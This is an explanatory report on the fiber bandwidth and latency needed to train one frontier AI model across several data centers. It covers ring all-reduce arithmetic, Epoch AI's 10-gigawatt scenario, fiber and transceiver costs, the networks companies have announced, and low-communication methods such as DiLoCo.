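# Interconnect bandwidth needed to train one frontier model across several data centers

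## How much data must pass between sites at each training step

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, takes many thousands of specialized chips working together for months. Developers prefer to keep those chips on one campus, where short cables connect them. In multi-site training, several data centers share one run, and optical fiber carries data between them over tens to thousands of kilometers. The bandwidth of a fiber link is the amount of data it carries per second, measured in terabits per second (Tbps, 10^12 bits per second) or petabits per second (Pbps, 10^15 bits per second). Its latency is the delay before data arrives, about 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, and adding bandwidth does not reduce it.

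The main reason to accept such distances is electric power. The largest AI data center in operation in November 2026, the Amazon site at New Carlisle that serves Anthropic, could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, according to the research nonprofit Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Yet Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) cites projections of 10-gigawatt training clusters by the end of the decade. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said some places could readily support 1 gigawatt but 5 would be hard.

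Training compute is also growing faster than the largest data centers. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a run, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. By its count, the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Longer runs have made up part of the difference, but Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months per run and expects frontier models to reach it around 2027. After that, developers who want to keep compute growing at the same rate will need more chips per run, and one campus may not hold them. Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to build each site as large as they can and to divide a run between sites only when they must.

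### What the sites exchange

A language model consists mainly of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts in steps. At each step, the chips run a batch of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), forward through the model's layers to produce predictions. They then work backward from the errors to compute the gradient, a list that holds one adjustment for every parameter. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Finally, the chips use the gradient to update the parameters.

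The simplest way to divide training among sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a copy of the whole model, processes its share of the batch and computes its own gradient. The copies must stay identical, so before updating them the sites combine their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, which gives every site the same total. Training is synchronous if all the sites wait for this exchange at every step. The traffic depends on the number of parameters, so a site sends the same amount of data per step whether it has processed a million tokens or a billion.

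Inside a site, engineers divide the model as well. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the multiplication by a single layer's parameters and must combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains. A large model therefore needs hundreds of exchanges per step, compared with one for data parallelism. Tensor parallelism also moves more data, because every token in the batch has its own partial results. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives formulas for the traffic of each method. In those formulas, the ratio of tensor-parallel to data-parallel traffic for a two-way split is the batch size divided by the inner width of a layer. Falcon-180B, a language model from 2023, had a batch of about 4.2 million tokens and an inner width of about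 49,000, so tensor parallelism between two sites would have moved about 85 times as much data as data parallelism.

A third method, pipeline parallelism, assigns whole layers to different groups of chips. It moves much less data, but each group has to wait for the previous group's output, so engineers must split the batch into many small pieces to keep the chips busy. Epoch AI's multi-site scenario uses only data parallelism between sites and keeps the other two methods within each site.

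### The bandwidth formula

The bandwidth a link needs is the data per exchange divided by the time allowed for it. Suppose that M sites form a ring, each with a link to two neighbors, and that the gradient has N parameters at b bits each. The sites cut the gradient into M pieces. In a one-way ring, each piece travels from site to site and picks up every site's contribution. After M − 1 hops it holds the full sum, and another M − 1 hops bring that sum to everyone. Each link therefore carries

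2 × (M − 1)/M × N × b bits

in a single direction. If the sites use both directions of the ring at once, the load splits evenly, and each link carries

(M − 1)/M × N × b bits each way.

With more than a few sites, each link carries about one whole gradient in each direction per training step, and adding sites hardly changes this amount.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show with a counting argument that better routing cannot reduce the total. Adding up one number across M sites takes at least M − 1 messages before any site can hold the complete sum, and the other M − 1 sites must each then receive at least one more. The ring achieves exactly this minimum. Sending less data therefore requires using fewer bits per parameter or exchanging less often, as in DiLoCo, where each site takes many steps alone before the sites combine their changes.

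Propagation delay comes on top, and it uses up part of the time allowed:

bandwidth = data per exchange / (time allowed − latency)

In a one-way ring, the data goes around twice. Epoch AI uses a two-way version, in which the sums start from both ends, meet in the middle and travel back out. This takes as long as one trip around the ring.

### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example

The 2025 article applies this to a run far larger than any so far. It places 23 data centers on a 4,800 km ring in the eastern United States, next to gas power plants that each have roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together the sites have 10 gigawatts, enough for about 3.7 million GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. In 100 days they could perform about 5×10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of xAI's Grok 4. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion active for each token,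 and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI sets the batch at 1.1 billion tokens, so the run takes about 1.8 million steps, or about 4.8 seconds per step over 100 days. Exchanging gradients between sites may lengthen the run by at most 5%, or five days, which allows about a quarter of a second per step. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits. A link of 6 Pbps in each direction carries it in about 190 milliseconds, and light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel the ring. The total is about 220 milliseconds, just within the limit. Switches add a negligible delay of about 28 microseconds per site.

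Six petabits per second is about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost less than 1% as much as building the data centers. The servers could also handle this traffic, since the smallest site would have about 1,530 racks with a combined network port capacity of 44 Pbps.

Epoch AI's figure of 6 Pbps assumes that the chips are idle during the exchange. Epoch AI calls this pessimistic, since a site can start sending the gradients of the last layers while it is still computing those of the earlier ones. The article does not calculate how much this would reduce the bandwidth needed, but its figures allow an estimate. The backward pass takes about two thirds of a step, here 3.2 seconds. Spreading the exchange over all of that time would lower the requirement to roughly 0.35 Pbps, a seventeenth of Epoch AI's figure. This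 is a best case, because the gradients of the first layers appear only at the end of the pass, and if a site processes its share of the batch in several portions, none of its gradients is final until the last portion.

The share of parameters active for each token matters about as much. The model uses only 4 trillion of its 72 trillion parameters for a given token, but the sites must exchange gradients for all of them. A model with the same arithmetic per token and no inactive parameters would send one eighteenth of the data, so about 0.33 Pbps would be enough even without any overlap.

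### Why batch size decides what binds

The 4.8-second step follows from the batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which is an extrapolation. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3 was trained with batches of at most 63 million tokens.

Developers cannot simply choose the batch that suits their network. The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to adjust the model, and more tokens make the estimate more precise. While batches are small, doubling the batch halves the number of steps. Beyond a certain point, the critical batch size, the estimate is already good and more tokens per step speed up learning very little. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, express the cost this way:

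tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

A run at exactly the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of tokens to reach the same result. The five extra days in Epoch AI's scenario do not account for these extra tokens, though a single campus that used the same batch size to finish in 100 days would need them too.

Bergsma and colleagues trained around 400 models and found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, whatever the size of the model. Epoch AI extended that curve to 2,000 trillion tokens to get its figure of 1.1 billion tokens. Two earlier results give the shape of the curve decent support. Zhang and colleagues used a different training setup and found an exponent of 0.47, close to Bergsma and colleagues' 0.462. The curve also fits an older experiment on the language model BERT. It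 predicts a critical batch of about 12 million tokens for that experiment, and the engineers saw no further speedup when they doubled the batch to 16.8 million. But Epoch AI's hypothetical dataset is about 3,600 times larger than the largest one in Bergsma and colleagues' main experiments, which had 549 billion tokens, and the largest model in those experiments had 3.3 billion parameters.

Newer work does not settle the matter. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) finds that the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest prediction error for a fixed number of training tokens, grows with about the 0.57 power of that number. Extended to 2,000 trillion training tokens, the formula gives an optimal batch of about 305 million tokens. The three earlier formulas in the paper's comparison give between 45 million and 2.9 billion. The optimal batch is smaller than the critical batch, so these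 numbers don't contradict Epoch AI's, but they show how widely reasonable formulas diverge when extended this far.

The table repeats the bandwidth calculation for three batch sizes, with Epoch AI's other assumptions unchanged. The results are derived from Epoch AI's figures but do not appear in its article.

| Batch size (tokens) | Time per step | Latency as share of step | Bandwidth if the exchange adds 5% | Bandwidth if it fills the backward pass |
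|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 million | 0.27 s | 9% | none is enough | 7 Pbps |
| 305 million | 1.3 s | 1.8% | 26 Pbps | 1.3 Pbps |
| 1.1 billion | 4.8 s | 0.5% | 5.2 Pbps | 0.35 Pbps |

With DeepSeek-V3's batch size, the time light takes to travel around the ring alone uses about 9% of each step. This exceeds the 5% budget, and adding fiber would not reduce it. Latency is the main constraint for batches smaller than about 110 million tokens, so a company has to shorten the ring, exchange gradients during computation or accept a longer training run. For larger batches, the main constraint is bandwidth, which the company can buy.

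An earlier Epoch AI analysis, on whether AI scaling could continue to 2030, concluded that latency was unlikely to be the limiting constraint. It assumed a one-way exchange that makes two circuits of an 11,000 km loop across the United States in 110 milliseconds. About 240 million such exchanges fit into 300 days, which at 60 million tokens per batch would allow a run of about 6×10^31 FLOP. That ceiling leaves no time for computing, because the signals are in transit for the entire 300 days. If latency may take up only 5% of the time, the number of steps falls 20-fold. The number of parameters suited to the amount of data also falls 20-fold, so the ceiling drops 400-fold, to about 1.5×10^29 FLOP. Overlapping communication with the backward pass would recover most of this loss.

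The same analysis found that one 51.2 Tbps switch would need 4.9 seconds to exchange the 8-bit gradients of a 16-trillion-parameter model. It projected that links between pairs of data centers would reach 4 to 20 Pbps by 2030, enough for training runs of 3×10^29 to 2×10^31 FLOP, and concluded that power would run short before bandwidth.

### Limits inside the cluster

Moving data can also hold up a run in places other than the long-distance links. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's theoretical model of a whole training cluster gives two limits for three-month runs. Chips begin to lose efficiency above about 2×10^28 FLOP, and runs reach a "latency wall" near 2×10^31 FLOP that adding chips cannot overcome.

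Splitting the work too finely causes the loss of efficiency. To finish a larger run in the same three months, a company has to use more GPUs, so each GPU gets a smaller block of every matrix multiplication. Halving a block's three dimensions cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data to be moved only fourfold. Eventually the GPU spends its time waiting for data from its own memory or from other GPUs. In the simulation, the utilization of Nvidia H100 GPUs in groups of eight drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when the training run reaches about 2×10^28 FLOP.

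The latency wall comes from work that has to happen in sequence. In Epoch AI's plain account of the model, a network of 120 blocks needs 480 matrix multiplications one after another in each step, and each takes at least about 9 microseconds. A step therefore lasts at least 4.3 milliseconds. Larger models need more training tokens, about 20 per parameter under the usual rule, and so more steps. The largest number of parameters N that fits into the available time is

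N = (training time × batch size) / (80 × number of blocks × latency per multiplication)

With three months and a batch of 4 million tokens, N comes to about 400 trillion, which corresponds to 2×10^31 FLOP.

Both limits apply mainly within a cluster, because they arise from traffic in and between neighboring GPUs at every layer. Data parallelism between sites incurs the network delay only around the exchange at the end of each step, but that delay is much longer. With batches of only 4 million tokens, the 24-millisecond delay of Epoch AI's ring would be more than five times the 4.3 milliseconds inside the cluster, and the distance between sites would be the tighter limit.

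Batch size also governs the limits inside each site. In the simplified version of the model, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the batch size. When Epoch AI used the faster batch-size growth that Zhang and colleagues had measured, efficiency began to fall at about 3×10^30 FLOP instead of 2×10^28. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run, at 5×10^28 FLOP, exceeds the original threshold. The article assumes that engineers have solved the coordination inside each site, which large batches would help them do.

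In 2024, Epoch AI expected frontier training runs to reach 2×10^28 FLOP around late 2027, which still looks about right. The largest known run, Grok 4 from July 2025, used about 5×10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. At fivefold growth a year, runs would reach 2×10^28 FLOP 2.3 years later, in late 2027. An estimate in the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* puts the frontier models of early 2026 at about 10^27 FLOP, and the same growth rate from there gives early 2028.

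It is less certain that efficiency will fall at that point, because the threshold applies to H100s that communicate at full speed only within groups of eight, and the racks in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt scenario already join 72 GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that efficient runs would extend to about 4×10^29 FLOP if every H100 in a cluster could communicate at that full speed.

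## What fiber networks can carry and what companies have built

A 6 Pbps link, as in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt scenario, would carry far more data than any single optical fiber can. Companies reach such bandwidth by laying many fibers and sending as much data as possible through each.

### How a fiber pair reaches its capacity

Long-distance links run over fiber pairs, which are two strands of glass that carry light, one for each direction. Transceivers at both ends turn electrical signals into light and back. Inside a data center, an 800 Gbps transceiver often spreads its signal over eight fiber pairs at 100 Gbps each. Telecom equipment sends 20 to 40 Tbps or more through a single pair. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains how it does this.

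Part of the gain comes from packing more bits into each symbol, the smallest unit of the signal. Transceivers for short cables vary only the brightness of the light, using four levels to carry 2 bits per symbol. Long-distance transceivers use two waves a quarter of a cycle apart, each with four possible amplitudes, which makes 16 combinations, or 4 bits. They do this in two polarizations (directions in which the light vibrates) at once, for 8 bits per symbol. Dedicated telecom systems on good fiber can reach 12 bits per symbol.

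Most of the gain comes from using many wavelengths. Engineers tune each transceiver to a slightly different wavelength and merge the beams into one fiber. A fiber pair with 64 wavelengths carries 25.6 Tbps at 400 Gbps each, or 51.2 Tbps at 800 Gbps each. Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025) describes the 800 Gbps design for links between AI data centers. Patel and colleagues describe a system with 152 wavelengths, which could carry 121.6 Tbps at 800 Gbps each.

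| Link capacity, each way | Pairs at 25.6 Tbps | Pairs at 51.2 Tbps | Pairs at 121.6 Tbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Pbps | 40 | 20 | 9 |
| 5 Pbps | 196 | 98 | 42 |
| 6 Pbps | 235 | 118 | 50 |

These are manageable numbers, since companies that dig a trench in a metropolitan area tend to lay hundreds or thousands of pairs at once.

Light fades as it travels, so long routes need an amplifier every 60 to 100 km and, after every third amplifier, a device that evens out signal strength across wavelengths. Some routes of thousands of kilometers also need electronics that rebuild and resend the signal. Meta's first AI links need no intermediate amplifier sites, because its design requires them only beyond 150 km. Meta expects such sites to be large, because they must amplify many fiber pairs, and to take extra time for construction and permits. Even its shorter links mostly require new fiber in the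 ground.

### SemiAnalysis's 2024 estimates

Patel and colleagues thought that bandwidth between campuses in the same region could grow to about 5 Pbps in the near future, and that 1 Pbps was reasonable between regions. They expected models on the order of 100 trillion parameters. At 4 bytes per parameter, the weights (the parameter values themselves) would take this long to send:

100 trillion × 4 bytes = 400 terabytes = 3.2 petabits

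3.2 petabits / 5 Pbps = 0.64 seconds

Patel and colleagues concluded that exchanging weights between campuses would not be a major bottleneck. At 1 Pbps, the same calculation gives a transfer time of 3.2 seconds. In Epoch AI's scenario, a training step lasts 4.8 seconds, so the 1 Pbps transfer would take two thirds of a step, compared with 13% for the transfer Patel and colleagues calculated. They envisioned an exchange every couple of steps, which would reduce the average delay per step, and sending 16 bits per parameter instead of 32 would halve both transfer times.

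The 0.64 seconds is the time for one transfer across one link at its full rate. A complete all-reduce across many sites would take about 1.3 seconds in a one-way ring or 0.64 seconds in a two-way ring, plus latency and any extra time if the links run below their full rate.

Patel and colleagues present the two bandwidth figures as reasonable assumptions and do not derive them from a particular network. Their report's section on OpenAI's and Microsoft's plans is behind a paywall.

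### What a petabit network costs

Patel and colleagues argue that bandwidth is cheap to add because permits and trenches make up most of the cost of a route. In their example, laying 1,000 fiber pairs between Phoenix and Dallas would cost only slightly more than laying 200.

Epoch AI's figures put the cost of burying a cable at about $53,300 per kilometer, the US median for underground installation, plus about $57 per kilometer for each fiber pair. At those rates, a route with 200 pairs would cost about $64,700 per kilometer and one with 1,000 pairs about $110,300. That 70% increase is more than "slightly", but it is still good value for five times the capacity. The trench costs more than the fiber up to about 935 pairs, well above what a 6 Pbps link needs.

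Epoch AI estimates that the fiber for its 4,800 km ring would cost $290 million, including installation, and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than half a percent of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, present a newer Meta switch with a capacity of 102.4 Tbps, twice that of the model in Epoch AI's estimate.

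The cost list leaves out the long-distance transceivers, however, and they probably cost more than everything on it. Each end of a 6 Pbps link needs 7,500 transceivers running at 800 Gbps, so 23 links need 345,000. Every $1,000 in the price of a transceiver adds $345 million to the total. The prices in the table are assumptions, not quotes from sellers.

| Assumed price per transceiver | Cost of transceivers | Network total | Share of data center construction |
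|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.35 billion | $0.76 billion | 0.8% |
| $5,000 | $1.7 billion | $2.1 billion | 2.4% |
| $10,000 | $3.5 billion | $3.9 billion | 4.3% |

The network stays below 1% of construction costs only if a transceiver costs less than about $1,400. Even at $10,000 per transceiver, the network would add only 1.6% to the combined cost of the buildings and the $150 billion of GPU racks inside them. Epoch AI's broader conclusion, that a company able to afford the data centers can afford the network, holds despite the omission.

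The argument about trenches is weaker, because adding fiber costs much less than equipping it to carry data. The glass for one more fiber pair costs about $12,000 on a link of average length in this ring, about 209 km. Using that pair at full capacity takes 128 transceivers, which cost $640,000 at $5,000 each.

Amplifiers may also add to the cost. Epoch AI estimates that they cost $500 to $1,000 per kilometer, or at most $4.8 million for the whole ring. With a site every 80 km, that is $40,000 to $80,000 per site, which seems low for equipment that has to serve 118 fiber pairs. If the estimate covers only one pair, amplifiers for all 118 would cost roughly $280 million to $570 million.

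Power is a minor concern. Meta says its plug-in transceivers draw an extra 10 to 15 watts each, so 345,000 of them would use about 5 extra megawatts in a 10-gigawatt network.

### Whether latency binds before bandwidth

Patel and colleagues expect latency to become the limiting factor in the longer term because they consider bandwidth cheap to add. A round trip between the US coasts takes at least 43.2 milliseconds, a delay they consider hard to overcome for standard synchronous training.

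By their own figures, bandwidth is a tighter limit than latency. The 3.2-second transfer between regions takes 74 times as long as that round trip. A link would need about 74 Pbps to send the data in the time of one round trip. Bandwidth is also the tighter limit in Epoch AI's scenario, though it would not be with small batches.

In an experiment, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then split the same number of GPUs evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Training across the two sites ran at more than 96% of the single-site speed. The GPUs first combined gradients within each site, then exchanged the results between sites in small pieces while other work continued, so most of the delay did not slow training.

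The measured round trip was 21 milliseconds, about twice the 10 milliseconds that 1,000 km of fiber would give. Real cables rarely follow a straight line and equipment adds delay, so latency estimates based on map distance are too low. The experiment is weaker evidence about bandwidth, because NVIDIA does not give the link's capacity and the model's gradient is much smaller than the one in Epoch AI's scenario. At 16 bits per parameter, it is about 5.4 terabits, roughly 1/200 the size.

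Companies still try to keep distances short. Meta says latency affects the performance of its clusters, so it looks for new sites close to existing ones and widens the search only until it has enough power. In *Infinite scale*, Microsoft calls the speed of light a key bottleneck and says it builds its AI data centers with two stories to shorten the cables. That concern applies mostly within a site.

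### Networks in operation and networks announced

By November 2026, the industry called linking data centers into one cluster "scale-across" networking. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) lists Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies pursuing it. The figures companies publish about these networks measure different things, and few give the capacity of a link between two sites.

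Microsoft has the longest confirmed connection built for training across data centers. Its Fairwater data center in Atlanta opened in October 2025, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network, the AI WAN, that joins it to the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Microsoft finished the first data center on that campus by June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online 'world's most powerful supercomputer' in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the campus has 369 megawatts for computing hardware so far. A news aggregator's *Microsoft activates Fairwater AI superfactory linking Atlanta and Wisconsin* gives the distance between the sites as roughly 700 miles (1,130 km), which light in fiber needs at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel.

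Microsoft says it has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the AI WAN. If the company counts every strand separately, that is enough for about 85 fiber pairs over a 700-mile link, which could carry 4.4 Pbps at 51.2 Tbps per pair. But the fiber is spread across the United States, so the actual link may have far fewer pairs.

Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud business, gave a better clue at a company conference in 2025, when he said that the AI WAN supports up to 400 terabits of bandwidth. The remark is quoted by Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large computing systems. Guthrie did not say whether he meant one route or the entire network. If he meant 0.4 Pbps on one route, that would fill eight fiber pairs. It is a fifteenth of Epoch AI's 6 Pbps, but slightly more than the 0.35 Pbps that would be enough in the best case, with the exchange spread over the whole backward pass. Microsoft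 may have expanded the network since.

Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio is more compact. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, a SemiAnalysis report from July 2026, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues count 27 data centers on six campuses. Five campuses lie within 6 km of each other, and the sixth is 75 to 80 km away. The cluster was partly in operation by July. They say the central hub is set to provide about 22 Pbps across the whole cluster, a total that is not comparable with Epoch AI's 6 Pbps for a single link. An even split would give each campus about 3.7 Pbps, though Meta has no obvious reason to divide it that way.

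Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives a larger figure, 16 to 48 Pbps for each pair of regions, as an example of what its design can reach. Links of that size, if Meta builds them, will far exceed the 1 Pbps between regions that SemiAnalysis assumed in 2024. Chips will still communicate less freely between buildings than within them, because the network inside each building can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as the layer above it can accept. This arrangement suits data parallelism, which produces lighter traffic. Kan and colleagues expect Meta to connect campuses up to 2,000 km apart for its later clusters.

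Google has built AI campuses near each other for years. Patel and colleagues described three sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs, about 15 miles apart, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. They expected the four to form a gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026, with a second one around Columbus, Ohio. In *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (2026), Koley and Singh confirm that the company spreads AI work across campuses to get around the power limits of single sites. Traffic on Google's long-distance network grew tenfold from 2020 to 2025.

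In April 2026, Google announced a network called Virgo for its newest AI chips (TPUs). Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) write in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that it can connect 134,000 TPUs in one data center and more than a million across several sites in one training cluster. Google has not announced a training run of that size. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) write in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* that Virgo can carry 47 Pbps between two halves of a single network of 134,000 chips. A separate network, Jupiter, connects the sites, but Siman-Tov and Singh do not give its capacity.

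Smaller companies have begun to build such links too. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a connection by the data center operator WhiteFiber that carries 136 Tbps over 83 km, about the capacity of three fiber pairs.

### Training runs confirmed to have used several sites

Google was the first large developer to report a multi-site run. It trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra on pods of 4,096 TPUs in several data centers, according to *Gemini* (2023). Training used data parallelism between pods and split the model only within each pod. Google wrote that its network had enough bandwidth and low enough latency for ordinary synchronous training.

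Google trained Gemini 2.5 the same way, on pods of 8,960 newer chips. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reports that the chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) compares this with 97% for Gemini 1.0, which was trained on a smaller scale. The lost time went to recovering from hardware failures, which interrupted the run several times an hour, so neither percentage measures how much the distance between sites slowed training.

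That distance may have been small. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 2.5 needed 2 to 20 pods and suspects they were in two to four neighboring buildings, perhaps all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. Its central estimate is that the run required only 40 megawatts. If that is right, the run shows that synchronous training works across several buildings but provides little evidence about links of hundreds of kilometers.

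OpenAI has confirmed less about GPT-4.5. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company "had to go to multicluster training" because no single cluster it had could supply enough computing power (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). He did not say how far apart the clusters were or how they exchanged data. His main concern for a run ten times larger was coping with failures.

In the documents above, neither Microsoft nor Meta names a model trained across its new network. Microsoft says the Fairwater sites should support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. The longest distance in any confirmed test is therefore still the 1,000 km between NVIDIA's two sites, and that test used a much smaller model.

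### The predicted shift to asynchronous training

In 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all been trained synchronously, but that a shift back to asynchronous training was under way. They thought sites might send updates to central servers whenever the updates were ready. In the near term, they expected frequent synchronization within a campus and less frequent synchronization over longer distances. They suggested that Google's software for synchronous training across campuses could become a handicap.

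Two years later, there is little public evidence of this shift in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text. Google's report on Gemini 2.5, published ten months after the forecast, describes synchronous training. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, described the Fairwater network similarly, saying that all the GPUs share their results and then update the model at the same time, so one slow connection delays the rest. An OpenAI paper on power use, which Lockwood quotes, also describes such jobs as synchronous, with their machines in one data center or in several on the same electricity grid.

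Companies may be using asynchronous methods without announcing them. Patel and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers had almost stopped publishing how they handle failures in large runs. But the forecast was based partly on the idea that latency would make synchronous training impractical, and NVIDIA's experiment is evidence against that.

Kan and colleagues repeat the idea in a weaker form in their July 2026 report. They write that latency forces Meta to use asynchronous strategies, since a signal needs at least half a millisecond to reach a site 100 km away. That delay is small next to the 21-millisecond round trip in NVIDIA's test. They add that pretraining can run synchronously in one region, while reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model practices tasks, can spread around the world. It is unclear how large a "region" they mean. Elsewhere in the report, the word refers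 to a part of Meta's network that fits into one room, which would mean that Meta keeps pretraining in a single room. Meta uses the word for an area with several data center buildings, and if the report does the same here, Meta could already pretrain synchronously across buildings, much as Google does.

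## Training methods that need less bandwidth

In NVIDIA's experiment and Google's Gemini runs, the sites exchanged gradients at every step. The best-studied way to exchange less often is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It grew out of federated learning, in which many devices train one model together without sharing their data.

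### DiLoCo step by step

1. All sites start with the same weights, and each has its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps, often 30 to 500. It uses AdamW, the usual optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) for language models.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old shared weights. The result, the outer gradient, has one number per parameter, like an ordinary gradient.
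4. The sites average their outer gradients in an all-reduce.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, applies this average to the old shared weights, and every site starts the next round from the result.

The simplest outer optimizer would subtract the whole average, which amounts to averaging the sites' weights. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each change over into the next round:

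v(new) = w(old) − η × average outer gradient

w(new) = v(new) + β × (v(new) − v(old))

Here w is the shared weights, v is an intermediate value, η is the outer learning rate (often 0.7) and β is the momentum (usually 0.9). If the sites' updates keep pointing in the same direction, the steps grow longer. Douillard, Feng and colleagues found that this method worked much better than plain averaging.

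DiLoCo trained a model of 150 million parameters with eight workers that synchronized every 500 steps (H = 500). The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same data and compute. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A third run processed the same data in smaller batches over eight times as many steps and reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. The large batch in the data-parallel run therefore made the model learn less from the same data, which probably helped DiLoCo in the comparison.

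DiLoCo cuts total traffic by a factor of H because the sites send one gradient-sized list only every H steps. Peak traffic stays the same because each site still sends the whole list at once, while its chips sit idle. The link is then unused until the next exchange.

For this reason, the bandwidth a company must install falls by a factor of less than H. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated a 671-billion-parameter model with 20-second steps in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, data parallelism needed 687 Gbps and DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 72 Gbps, so cutting traffic a hundredfold reduced the required bandwidth about tenfold. At 687 Gbps, the model's 16-bit gradient takes about 16 seconds to send, so data parallelism must be sending most of it during the backward pass, an overlap that plain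 DiLoCo lacks.

### Streaming DiLoCo

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reduces peak bandwidth by dividing the model into fragments of three layers and sending one at a time. Each fragment still trains for H steps between exchanges. With H = 100 and two fragments, the first fragment is sent at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, so its peak is an eighth of that for sending the whole model at once.

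The chips also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined update arrives a few steps later, each site blends it into its current weights. The update is slightly out of date by then, but in tests on a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss (the prediction error on unseen text) by less than 0.2%. The developers recommend at most five steps, because longer delays save little more time.

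Finally, the sites send each value in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent. They use 32-bit precision to add the values they receive, which keeps training stable.

Together, these changes cut the traffic for a one-billion-parameter model from 441 terabytes to 1.1 terabytes, a factor of 400. Exchanging data every 100 steps reduces traffic by a factor of 100, and using 4 bits instead of 16 reduces it by another factor of four. After 250 billion tokens, the model had the same loss as one trained with data parallelism. This test used only two replicas (copies of the model that train separately).

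Fragments also seem to help keep training stable. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a five-step delay but without fragments diverged (its error grew out of control) after about 900 steps. More frequent exchanges did not prevent this.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

In both earlier versions, one slow or broken site can hold up all the others. Google removed this dependence in April 2026 with *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026). The method divides the chips into independent "learners", each with its own copy of the model, and adds a central synchronizer that runs on ordinary processors.

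A learner never waits for the others. After each step, it sends its progress to the synchronizer. When a fragment is due for an update, the synchronizer waits for a minimum number of learners, the quorum, to report. It then allows a short grace window for more to join, as long as the exchange can still finish on time. It combines their fragments, giving more weight to learners that have processed more tokens, and sends the result back. A failed learner has no influence on that update.

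Google set the quorum to one in most tests, which makes the grace window important. In a test with eight learners on two generations of chips, a quorum of one without a grace window lowered the average score on vision benchmarks from 37.6% to 25.7%. With the window, the score was 37.0%, and the chips did useful work 100% of the time, compared with 84% when the synchronizer waited for all eight learners.

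The main benefit is resilience to chip failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, 88% of the computing time was productive with eight learners. With data parallelism, the figure was 58%, even with software that could continue without the failed chips.

The team also simulated the bandwidth needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centers, with the chips computing 95% of the time.

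| Time per step | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 198 Gbps | 3.3 Gbps | 0.84 Gbps |
| 5 seconds | 40 Gbps | 0.68 Gbps | 0.17 Gbps |

With 16-bit values, this method needs 60 times less bandwidth than data parallelism. The model is split into 24 fragments and the learners exchange one per step, so each exchange is 24 times smaller. Each fragment also has nearly two steps to cross the link, about 2.5 times as long as a gradient has in data parallelism.

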